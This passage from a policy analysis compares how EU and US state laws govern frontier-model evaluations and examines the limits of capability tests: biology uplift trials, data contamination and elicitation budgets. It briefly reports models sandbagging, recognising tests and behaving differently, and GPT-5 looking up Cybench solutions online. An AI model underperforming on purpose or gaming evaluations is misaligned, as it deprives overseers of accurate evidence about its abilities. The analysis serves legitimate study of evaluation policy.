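Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the Act's term for frontier models, to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". As part of the evaluation, providers must conduct and document adversarial testing, or red-teaming. The Act does not identify the protocols. An annex lists benchmarks among the evidence the European Commission can consider when deciding whether a model belongs in this category, but it does not name any specific benchmarks.

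When the duty took effect in August 2025, the EU had no official technical standard for such evaluations. Until one exists, the Act lets providers rely on a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means. Once there is a harmonised European standard, providers that follow it will be presumed to comply, so Article 55 leaves room for much more specific test procedures later.

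The code's safety and security chapter has the most detailed testing requirements of any of these texts. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks. The cyber category covers models that enable people to carry out large attacks, so the three criminals who direct their model step by step would be relevant here even if they fell outside California's definition. The US state laws have no counterpart to the manipulation category.

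A signatory must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. During development, it runs lighter tests at points it sets in advance, for example after a certain amount of training. After release, it must generally update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, or sooner if it has reason to believe its original case for releasing a model no longer holds. These reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models.

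The choice of method remains with the developer. The code gives question sets, agent tasks, benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies as examples, among others, and it requires some open-ended testing to find behaviour that nobody expected. It then sets three conditions for rigour, which would rule out some ways of using Gatehouse:

- *Internal validity* means that the result is sound within the test itself. The three faulty networks in Gatehouse 1.0 would undermine it.
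- *External validity* means that the result is a fair guide to what the model would do outside the test, which is doubtful if nobody defends the simulated networks.
- *Reproducibility* means that another team with the same data, code and settings would get consistent results.

The code's elicitation requirements address a problem that an instruction simply to run Gatehouse leaves open. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to keep the test from understating what the model can do, including when the model deliberately performs below its ability (sandbagging). At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation that realistic attackers could manage and the way people are likely to use the model, such as with the same software tools. A developer would find it hard to defend a test that allows one attempt if attackers could retry many times.

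The code requires teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. A doctorate, the design of a widely used evaluation or three years of relevant work would each indicate suitable expertise. The developer must give the team adequate access to the model, including a version with minimal safeguards where appropriate, and enough computing power for long runs and repeats. Engineers should check the results for software bugs and refusals that could artificially lower the score. The code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks and methods, but does not set it as a minimum. Numbers like this one, which concern the testing process itself, are rare.

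Both the developer's own team and independent evaluators must test the model. The independent evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of model evaluations and suitable information security, and the developer must give them adequate access, time and resources. The developer may not store or analyse their inputs to the model or its outputs without their permission, since this could compromise the tests.

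Under one of two exceptions, a developer can go without outside evaluators if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is sensible while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it depends on the developer searching in good faith and judging candidates fairly.

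The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the older one, within a negligible margin, on relevant and up-to-date lightweight benchmarks. Of the provisions in these texts, this comes closest to a pass mark, because a low score can spare the developer an outside evaluation. But the code does not name the benchmarks, and the mark is another model's score, not a fixed number such as 20 networks. The worry about optimisation applies here too, because a developer that chooses the benchmarks has some influence over whether it qualifies for the exception.

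Signatories also decide how much risk is acceptable. They define tiers of risk, usually in terms of capabilities, and explain why a model falls safely below the tier that would make it unacceptable. The AI Office can challenge this reasoning, and signatories must supply random samples of their tests' inputs and outputs, which makes it harder to hide a badly run evaluation behind a summary score. Under the Act, the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the provider's information is insufficient or systemic risks need investigating.

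The code as a whole is a developed example of the third level, quality requirements for testing. It relies heavily on the phrase "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what developers already accept as best practice. The duty therefore becomes more demanding as testers find better methods, without any amendment, and the code avoids the usual form of lock-in. But two competent teams could disagree about what the state of the art is in a given month, and a developer may learn only after testing that the AI Office disagrees with its judgment.

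### Massachusetts would require frequent outside evaluations

The Massachusetts proposal relies less on the developer's own testing. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, described it as an attempt to set the country's most stringent state-level AI safeguards. It began as part of an economic development bill, *Senate No. 3178* (Massachusetts Senate, 2026). An amendment, *Senate No. 3224* (Massachusetts Senate, 2026), added outside evaluations, and the Senate included the amendment in the version it passed, S.3228.

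The amendment would create three duties for large developers. First, they would publish a risk report at least every 180 days, covering the models they have released and any substantially more capable ones they use internally. The report would have to address each category of catastrophic risk and give enough evidence and reasoning for "a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion". Second, they would have an auditor check once a year that they comply with the section of the law on developers' duties, except for the risk report. Third, they would have one or more independent evaluators assess each category of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. The risk report would go to the evaluators, who are better placed than the auditor to judge its technical claims.

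The two timetables do not align well. A developer would have to engage an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report. If it published reports on day 0 and day 180, and each engagement led promptly to an evaluation, the evaluations would take place by about day 30 and day 210. Those dates are more than 120 days apart, so the developer would need another evaluation in between. This schedule would require about four evaluations a year, and some evaluators would review a risk report that others had already reviewed. A developer that published a report every 120 days could meet both requirements with about three.

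Evaluators would have to consider the models' capabilities, the likely threats and the developer's safeguards. They would also assess how far the models can automate AI research, and whether this increases catastrophic risk or makes that risk harder to monitor. They would judge the rigour of the developer's methods, state any disagreement with the developer's conclusions, and describe their own methods. The Massachusetts Senate's proposal would give them access to the developer's most capable models and require them to publish their report, with limited redactions, within 30 days of delivering it.

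The rules on independence are also fairly detailed. Evaluators could not depend financially on the developer, although it could pay them market rates if no other funding was available, and it could not tie payment to the result. They would have to declare their funding and other recent work for the developer to the attorney general. The attorney general would set standards for evaluators' qualifications and could publish ratings of their work, much as Anthropic has suggested to counter evaluator shopping.

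The amendment sets standards for evaluators but almost none for the tests. It has no equivalent of the EU code's requirements on elicitation, and it does not expressly require evaluators to run their own tests. An evaluator with access to the model could conceivably just read the developer's results, ask questions and write an assessment. It would have to disclose this when describing its methods, and the attorney general could give it a poor rating, but the text would not clearly forbid it. Evaluators could also choose different tests every 120 days. The developer must compare each risk report with the previous one, but evaluators would not have to make their results comparable with earlier ones or with those of other companies. The amendment also attaches no consequence to an alarming finding except publicity.

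The proposal may not become law. According to MAPC's *Senate Economic Development Bond Bill Summary (S.3228)* (2026), the Senate finished its debate on July 24. The House had already passed its own bill without any provisions on frontier AI. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that a committee from both chambers began negotiating on July 30 and was still negotiating on December 3. If the chambers do not agree by January 5, 2027, the bill will lapse.

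### The texts compared

The table uses the five levels of legal detail. Massachusetts falls between the second and third levels because it regulates who evaluates and what they must disclose, but not how well they must test. The AI Act on its own also falls there because it requires state-of-the-art protocols without defining what makes a protocol good enough. None of the texts names a test, as the fourth level requires, and none sets a score above which a developer may not release a model.

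| Text | Who assesses what | How often | Quality standard | Left open | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer assesses catastrophic risks under its own framework | Reports with each release; no testing interval | None beyond following the framework | Tests, effort, thresholds, use of outsiders | 2 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Framework must describe methods "in detail" | As in California, subject to agency rules | 2 |
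| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California, plus an outside audit of compliance | Audit every year from 2028 | Auditing standards for the audit, none for the tests | As in California | 2 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The provider evaluates the model and assesses systemic risks | No fixed interval | State-of-the-art protocols, adversarial testing | Which protocols to use | 2–3 |
| EU code of practice | The developer and, with exceptions, outside evaluators assess four listed risks and any others they find | Before release; report updates generally every six months for top models | Validity, reproducibility, elicitation, staffing, time | Choice of test, acceptable level of risk | 3 |
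| Massachusetts, S.3224 (proposed) | Outside evaluators assess each catastrophic risk; an auditor checks compliance | Evaluation every 120 days; audit every year | Independence, access, published methods | Choice of test, elicitation, effect of a bad result | 2–3 |

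## Do today's evaluations measure the dangers they are meant to measure?

None of these laws and bills names a test, so their drafters did not have to decide whether any existing test was good enough. A premise of the lock-in argument is that none is, because current tests do not reliably show whether a model is dangerous. Tests can be unreliable in several ways, and these call for different remedies.

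### How a test can mislead

A test with poor construct validity measures something other than the ability it is named after. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether a model can discover new security flaws in software. The tester gives the model a flawed program and hides some text that the model can reach only by exploiting the flaw. The model may find the text without discovering the flaw itself, either by remembering the solution from its training data or by looking the flaw up online. Cutting off internet access prevents the lookup but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers are online.

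Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions. A model with a 55 percent chance of breaking into each of the 40 Gatehouse networks breaks into 22 on average, so a law that forbids release at 20 or above should stop it. But if the attempts are independent, its score will fall below 20 by chance in about one run out of five. A developer that ran the test several times and reported the lowest score would probably get the model through.

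Predictive validity is how well a score predicts what happens outside the test. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had trained further to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores were still similar to those of more dependable models, so a buyer could not have detected the problem from the scores alone.

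A test can have one of these properties without the others. For instance, the three faulty networks in Gatehouse 1.0 might give the same result in every run and still not measure hacking ability.

### The review of 445 benchmarks

The broadest evidence on construct validity comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 articles that introduced a new language-model benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search for language-model benchmarks cut these to 2,189, and a small language model then screened out articles plainly off the subject, which left 522. Twenty-nine specialists read those and kept the 445.

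One specialist answered a detailed questionnaire about each article, covering what the benchmark was supposed to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them and what its creators claimed. A second reviewer sorted the answers into standard categories, and the specialist checked the result.

Of the 445 articles, 78.2 percent defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged almost half of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41 percent of all the articles gave a widely agreed definition. Just over half (53.4 percent) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks.

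16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and this figure matters most for a legal pass mark. Without these, a reader can't tell whether one model scored higher than another because it is better or by chance. A law with a pass mark of 20 on Gatehouse would treat models that score 19 and 21 very differently, even though the gap could be due to chance.

The review has limits. Two people who independently coded the same 46 articles agreed only moderately (an average of 0.524 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review and those that appear in specialist venues, and these include many dangerous-capability evaluations. Bean and colleagues therefore provide good evidence about common practice in the wider field, but not about any particular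 test of biological or hacking ability. A benchmark might also be good even if its creators never defined what it measures, but that would be hard for a legislator, or anyone else, to check.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Biology is an unusually good field for comparing written tests with practice, because researchers have both given models written tests and watched novices use them in a laboratory. The evidence is still indirect. According to Bengio and colleagues, studying AI assistance with actual weapons could break national security laws or international treaties, so researchers often measure help with similar but harmless procedures.

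Models do extremely well on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to an article by Luca Righetti for the evaluation organisation METR (2026).

A novice might not be able to get equally good answers out of the model, though. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had no scientific background. They answered written questions, alternating between tasks where they could use AI models and tasks where they had only the internet. The other 47 had a technical or scientific background and could program. They typically did one longer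 computing task each, either with the models or without.

Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, ran from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI did better than experts who had only the internet.

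All of that work took place at a desk. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI along with the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

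The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter, and with AI more than doubling it.

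Some of the other results look better for the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. Under their statistical model, the true value had a 95 percent probability of lying between 0.74 and 2.62.

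The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Its designers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core sequence. At the success rate observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its finding of no significant difference therefore falls well short of showing that there was no difference.

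The gain was fourfold on written tests and about 1.4-fold in the laboratory, but the two studies differed in their participants, tasks and definitions of success. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, warns against comparing such estimates directly, so the gap does not establish that written tests exaggerate the danger threefold. The two studies do show that nobody can infer the laboratory effect from the written score.

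### Why the results differ

Hong and colleagues think that benchmarks may make the models look better than they are, because experts write the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice a wrong answer. This fits the desk study, in which models working alone often beat the novices using them. Hands-on skill probably matters too. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching.

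Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND, examines a task in which participants had to choose the right materials before doing any manual work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, which suggested that clumsy laboratory work was the main obstacle.

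The participants' notebooks suggest that part of what looked like a lack of manual skill was a lack of good advice, and developers can improve a model's advice. Many participants had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempt, only 29 used materials and a method that could have worked. Measured against those 29, the success rate in the manual stage was as high as 41 percent, compared with 21 percent on the original count. The people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so the others might not have done as well even with the right materials.

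### What the trial can show about newer models

The trial measured how much mid-2025 models helped novices with four hours of training in using them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle poorly written prompts much better. A repeat of the trial with 2026 models could easily find a larger effect. The null result is so far poor evidence that current models are safe, and Hong and colleagues caution against using it as a worst-case estimate even for the models they tested.

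Some of the trial's findings do not depend on the model it tested. The trial measured how often novices succeed without AI, a rate experts had disagreed about. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, argues in his METR article that this baseline will make future results easier to interpret, such as a finding that AI raises the success rate by 15 percentage points. The trial also showed that models with expert-level scores on written tests can give novices little measurable help with a long practical task. The same could be true of newer models, but someone would have to test them.

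Such tests are still rare. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies conducted with human participants between 2023 and 2026. The two earlier laboratory studies it covers had 8 and 10 participants. In November 2026 the developer Reflection reported a small trial comparing its model Beam with a rival, Kimi K3. Novices planned a procedure but did not carry it out. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the results are not statistically significant and that nobody checked whether the plans would work. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

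Whether a trial measures the danger also depends on who the attackers are. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that lone actors mainly gain information from AI and still lack the skill to carry out a plan, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to act on the same information. A regulator can therefore learn little about such groups from a trial of individual novices. Righetti expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder to run, partly because experts are harder to recruit and success at something new is harder to define.

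Time is a bigger obstacle to laboratory trials than money. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, while METR estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. But the trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, and companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti therefore suggests running trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers can apply to every model. A law that required a full laboratory trial before each release would in practice prevent companies from releasing models frequently.

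### Why a low score can be worth more than a high one

Many dangerous-capability evaluations use a proxy task that is easier than the dangerous task itself. Answering questions about biology is easier than making a weapon, so a model that can't answer them is unlikely to be much help in making one. But a model that answers them well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, credit Righetti with this argument and consider it a more fundamental criticism of evaluations than the usual complaints about their quality.

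A low score on a biology quiz can be stronger evidence that a model is harmless than a high score is that it is dangerous. Suppose, hypothetically, that one model in ten is dangerous, and that 95 percent of dangerous models and 60 percent of harmless ones get a high score. A low score then reduces the probability that a model is dangerous from 10 percent to about 1.4 percent, while a high score raises it only to about 15 percent.

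A low score is reassuring only if dangerous models rarely get one. If careless testing gave 30 percent of dangerous models a low score, a low score would reduce the probability that a model is dangerous only to about 8 percent. The test also has to measure something an attacker needs. A model could fail a quiz on the history of virology and still give an attacker useful help in the laboratory.

The test also loses its value as models in general improve. If harmless models also get a high score 95 percent of the time, a high score leaves the probability that a model is dangerous at 10 percent, where it started. Something like this has happened in biology. Righetti writes that until recently companies could clearly rule out risk by pointing to benchmarks on which their models did worse than experts. Models now beat experts on most of those benchmarks, so the results no longer clearly rule out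 risk, but they don't clearly establish it either.

A test that a legislature could reasonably use to screen models could therefore be a bad basis for banning them. A law could excuse models from further testing if they did badly on an easy biology test run by competent testers. Few frontier models would qualify today, but the rule would do little harm. A law that banned every model that outscored virologists would have kept o3 off the market, even though participants in the laboratory trial showed no significant gain from using a set of models that included o3.

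People disagree about what to do with a model that scores high on an evaluation but hasn't been shown to be dangerous. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove the danger, and so wants tests convincing enough to justify measures such as pausing development. The policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe. OpenAI would probably have released o3 in 2025 under the first approach, but might not have under the second. Better tests would leave fewer models in this position, but the choice between the two approaches is political.

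### When the questions leak

Data contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. The model can then give the right answer without being able to work it out. Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the old ones were in their training data.

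Test questions can end up in a model's training data without anyone cheating, because people post them online and developers train models on enormous amounts of text. Bengio and colleagues report that most developers do not currently track or disclose this contamination, which makes it difficult for outsiders to correct for it. A benchmark can also become less informative without any leak if researchers keep the techniques that raise scores on it and drop the others, gradually fitting their models to that one test.

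People can also find leaked questions. In the desk study, a few participants came across questions from two of the public benchmarks online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on one of those benchmarks early.

Contamination raises scores in a dangerous-capability evaluation, so its direct result is a false alarm. It could also give a developer an excuse to dismiss an alarming score that was genuine. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators keep some questions secret and check for contamination from the start. They also mention tests that generate new tasks automatically.

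A statute that printed its test questions would make all of this harder. A legislature that wanted a common test could instead authorize a body to hold the questions and replace them, but developers would then have to accept a result they could not fully check.

Even when test questions are kept secret, models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common since January 2025 and could let dangerous abilities go undetected before release.

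### What the International AI Safety Report concludes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest thing to a collective scientific judgment on the subject. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. Its central conclusion is that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world, a problem it calls the "evaluation gap".

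Bengio and colleagues argue that many benchmarks don't accurately measure the ability they claim to assess, that good scores don't guarantee good behaviour in use, and that no set of tests can anticipate every way a widely used model might fail. They contrast AI with mature safety-critical industries, where systems often have to meet numerical reliability targets. Computer scientists cannot yet offer comparable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

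On biology, they find it unclear whether current evaluations overstate or understate the risk. Their evidence was published before December 2025, so it did not include the two novice studies published in February 2026. Those studies support their general conclusion about the gap and estimate its size for one kind of attacker and one generation of models.

The premise that the science is immature therefore has strong support. The UK government's own testers at the AI Security Institute, quoted by Scholefield and colleagues, have stated that evaluations cannot currently act as a "certification" that a system is safe. This is mainly an argument against pass marks. Evaluations still matter, because companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on them, according to Bengio and colleagues.

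### What evaluations do establish

Evaluations can show that a model lacks an ability if the task is a necessary step and the testers have tried hard to make the model succeed. They can also show change between models. If a 2026 model gives correct advice on a question that a 2025 model got wrong, something relevant has improved, even if nobody knows how much more dangerous the newer model is. Rodriguez and colleagues could identify specific mistakes that had disappeared, which is more useful to a safety team than a rise in an overall score.

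Inconclusive results can be enough to justify a precaution. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra safeguards against biological or chemical misuse after testing. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI did so without "definitive evidence" of danger, and Anthropic did so because it could not rule out that further testing would show its model had reached the relevant capability threshold. A false alarm that leads to extra safeguards means some legitimate users have requests refused, which is much less harmful than a false alarm that leads to a ban.

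Good studies also change what experts believe. The laboratory result surprised most of the specialists and professional forecasters who had tried to predict it, and Righetti reports that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that the range of biological risk forecasts narrowed notably after respondents saw the result and each other's predictions.

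The same forecasters estimated that an outbreak caused by humans would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. A regulator would need this kind of link between a test result and a level of risk to defend a pass mark, and in biology that link still rests on expert forecasts.

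## How much do results depend on the effort put into testing?

A test can measure the right ability and still give a misleadingly low score because the testers put in too little effort. The elicitation gap is the best score a model is known to be able to get on a test, minus its score in a particular run. If one team gets a model into 26 of the 40 Gatehouse networks and the developer's own run got it into 4, the gap is 22 networks.

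The best known score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, because another team may still find a better method, however many attempts have failed. Even the lower bound holds only if the model solved the tasks itself. When CAISI read the records of models working on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, it found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up a solution online.

Since nobody can measure a model's true maximum ability, testers need a more modest target. METR (2024) proposed measuring the abilities that people could plausibly bring out by working on a model after its training. Eli and Joel, in *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, describe an earlier report that expressed each gain from such work as the extra training computation a developer would have needed for the same improvement. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the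 UK government's AI Security Institute later likened the gains to those from 5 to 20 times more training computation.

### What testers can change

Besides switching off a model's safeguards, testers can improve how it works on a task. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tried five ways to improve one freely available model: more attempts, longer attempts, revised prompts, a revised workflow and further training. They assumed that an attacker had eight hours on one high-end chip, costing less than $36 in total, and no help from experts or stronger models. The model succeeded in 58 percent of single attempts on 36 tasks from a hacking contest for high-school students. The attacker's best options improved performance by more than 40 percent relative to that baseline.

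The tasks were easy and the model was fairly weak, so the experiment reveals little about attacks on hospitals. But it does show that a developer cannot dismiss an elicitation gap as too expensive to close. Letting the model revise its own instructions after each failure worked better than having it try again with the same ones. Further training on the model's own successes also helped, but longer training made its solutions more alike, which reduced the benefit of repeated attempts. An evaluator therefore cannot measure each improvement separately and add up the gains.

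### Twenty attempts at 5 percent

A model that rarely succeeds can still reach a high score if it has enough attempts. If it has a 5 percent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of solving it at least once in 20 attempts.

If all 40 Gatehouse networks were equally hard for this model, it would break into about 2 of them with one attempt at each, and about 26 with twenty. Its expected score would first exceed a 50 percent pass mark with fourteen attempts at each network.

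The assumption of equal difficulty matters a great deal. A model that always breaks into the same two networks and never into the other 38 also scores 2 out of 40, but twenty attempts would not change its score. Only repeated attempts would distinguish the two models and show that one is much more useful to a criminal who can keep trying.

Researchers at AISI have found a similar effect on a real benchmark. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. They gave each model the same amount of computing per question, 5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), either in one long run or divided among ten shorter ones. Averaged over six models, the single run answered 41.7 percent of the questions correctly, while at least one of the ten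 shorter runs was correct on 60.6 percent.

Whether the higher figure is right depends on what the attacker can do with ten answers. A hacker usually knows at once that a break-in has worked. A novice with ten different laboratory protocols may have no idea which one is correct, so counting the set as a success if any one of them is correct would exaggerate how much the model helps. The target also matters, and Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset, such as a copy of a program on the attacker's own computer, from those that react to failure, such as a login page that locks an account.

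The best way to divide a budget also changes as models improve. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally gained less than older ones from several short runs. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, though the sample was only 12 problems. A rule that prescribed ten short runs might therefore work well for older models but understate what newer ones can do.

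### Longer attempts

McFadyen and colleagues also measured how results change when each attempt can run for longer. They gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, the same simple software and much larger budgets than testers commonly allow, and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain from increasing the budget from the top of the usual range to the larger amount.

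| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

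The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25 percent on the same benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench's usual budget, by contrast, is tiny, yet a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

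On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit further answers added 25.2 points when it got automatic feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it did not. A law that specified the number of tokens but not the feedback would let the tester decide whether to provide it.

Hacking is one of the areas where larger token budgets matter most. AISI and the security company Irregular each ran some of their private hacking tests with unusually large budgets. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI also tested models on a longer exercise, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and none completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

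A small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, which may matter most for catastrophic risk. AISI estimates how long a hacking task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate drops below 80 percent. For the leading models, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

### Different software around the same model

A scaffold is the software that organises a model's work, for example by making it write a plan or check its progress. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, one model scored below 50 percent with one scaffold and above it with another. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33 percent with a simple scaffold. With the best public scaffold known to use it, the same model scored 62.2 percent. The best scaffolds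 often contain instructions written for the particular benchmark, so some of the difference may not carry over to other work.

Starace (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, running five models with three scaffolds on the same 139 questions, with three attempts planned at each. The questions required skills such as browsing the web and reading files. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points, but GPT-5.5's by only 6. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results did not support this.

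The 28-point difference leaves out attempts disrupted by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those attempts count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, so the difference may not be due to the scaffold alone. A difference of either size could still decide whether a model passes a test.

METR found much less room for improvement in a different setting. It had measured the length of software tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete with its own general-purpose scaffolds. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) repeated the measurements with commercial scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models, and neither was significantly better. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7 percent of samples, and Codex did so in 14.5 percent. Raising the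 budget for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result.

METR compared only two models, and its versions of the commercial scaffolds were still rough, but its results are good evidence that an elicitation gap can be small once a competent team has done the basic work. The size of the gap depends on the model, the task and the starting point, so a regulator could not correct every developer's score by adding the same number of points.

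### What a law would fix

A statute that names a test but not the elicitation method specifies little, as the bare instruction to run Gatehouse showed. Developers already make different choices when nobody prescribes them. According to Wei and colleagues, developers' reports on hacking tests list 12 attempts per task for OpenAI's o3 and 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Scores from a test named in law would look comparable even when they were not, which could mislead a regulator more than scores from openly different tests would.

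If the statute also fixes the elicitation, it may lock in an underestimate of what models can do. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. Suppose a law set the Gatehouse budget at 2 million tokens and the pass mark at 20 percent. The developer could lawfully release that model, although an attacker with a larger budget could raise its success rate well above 20 percent. AISI also finds that newer models gain more from larger budgets, so the underestimate would tend to grow.

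Evaluators can have good reasons to keep a budget artificially low. AISI capped one series of hacking tests at 2.5 million tokens, knowing that this understated the models' ability. Without the cap, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate how long a task they could handle. Keeping the cap constant also lets AISI compare one model with another. Such a cap is sensible for tracking progress but not for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

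A law could require both a run with fixed settings, for comparison, and one in which testers try as hard as they reasonably can. The computing need not be expensive. AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 each on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, so ten attempts at each of the 40 Gatehouse networks would cost around $4,000. Some tests need far more computing, and AISI cites a programming exercise in which a model used up to a billion tokens. Skilled labour is harder to save on. According to Starace, METR once spent two to three engineer-weeks adjusting scaffolds for two models.

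A regulator could also leave a safety margin, as METR (2024) suggested, to allow for improvements that people discover after the test. For example, it could act when a model solves 12 Gatehouse networks instead of 20. But the margin would have to come from experiments on similar models and tasks, because one that suited HealthBench would be far too small for hacking.

### Effort to match a realistic attacker's

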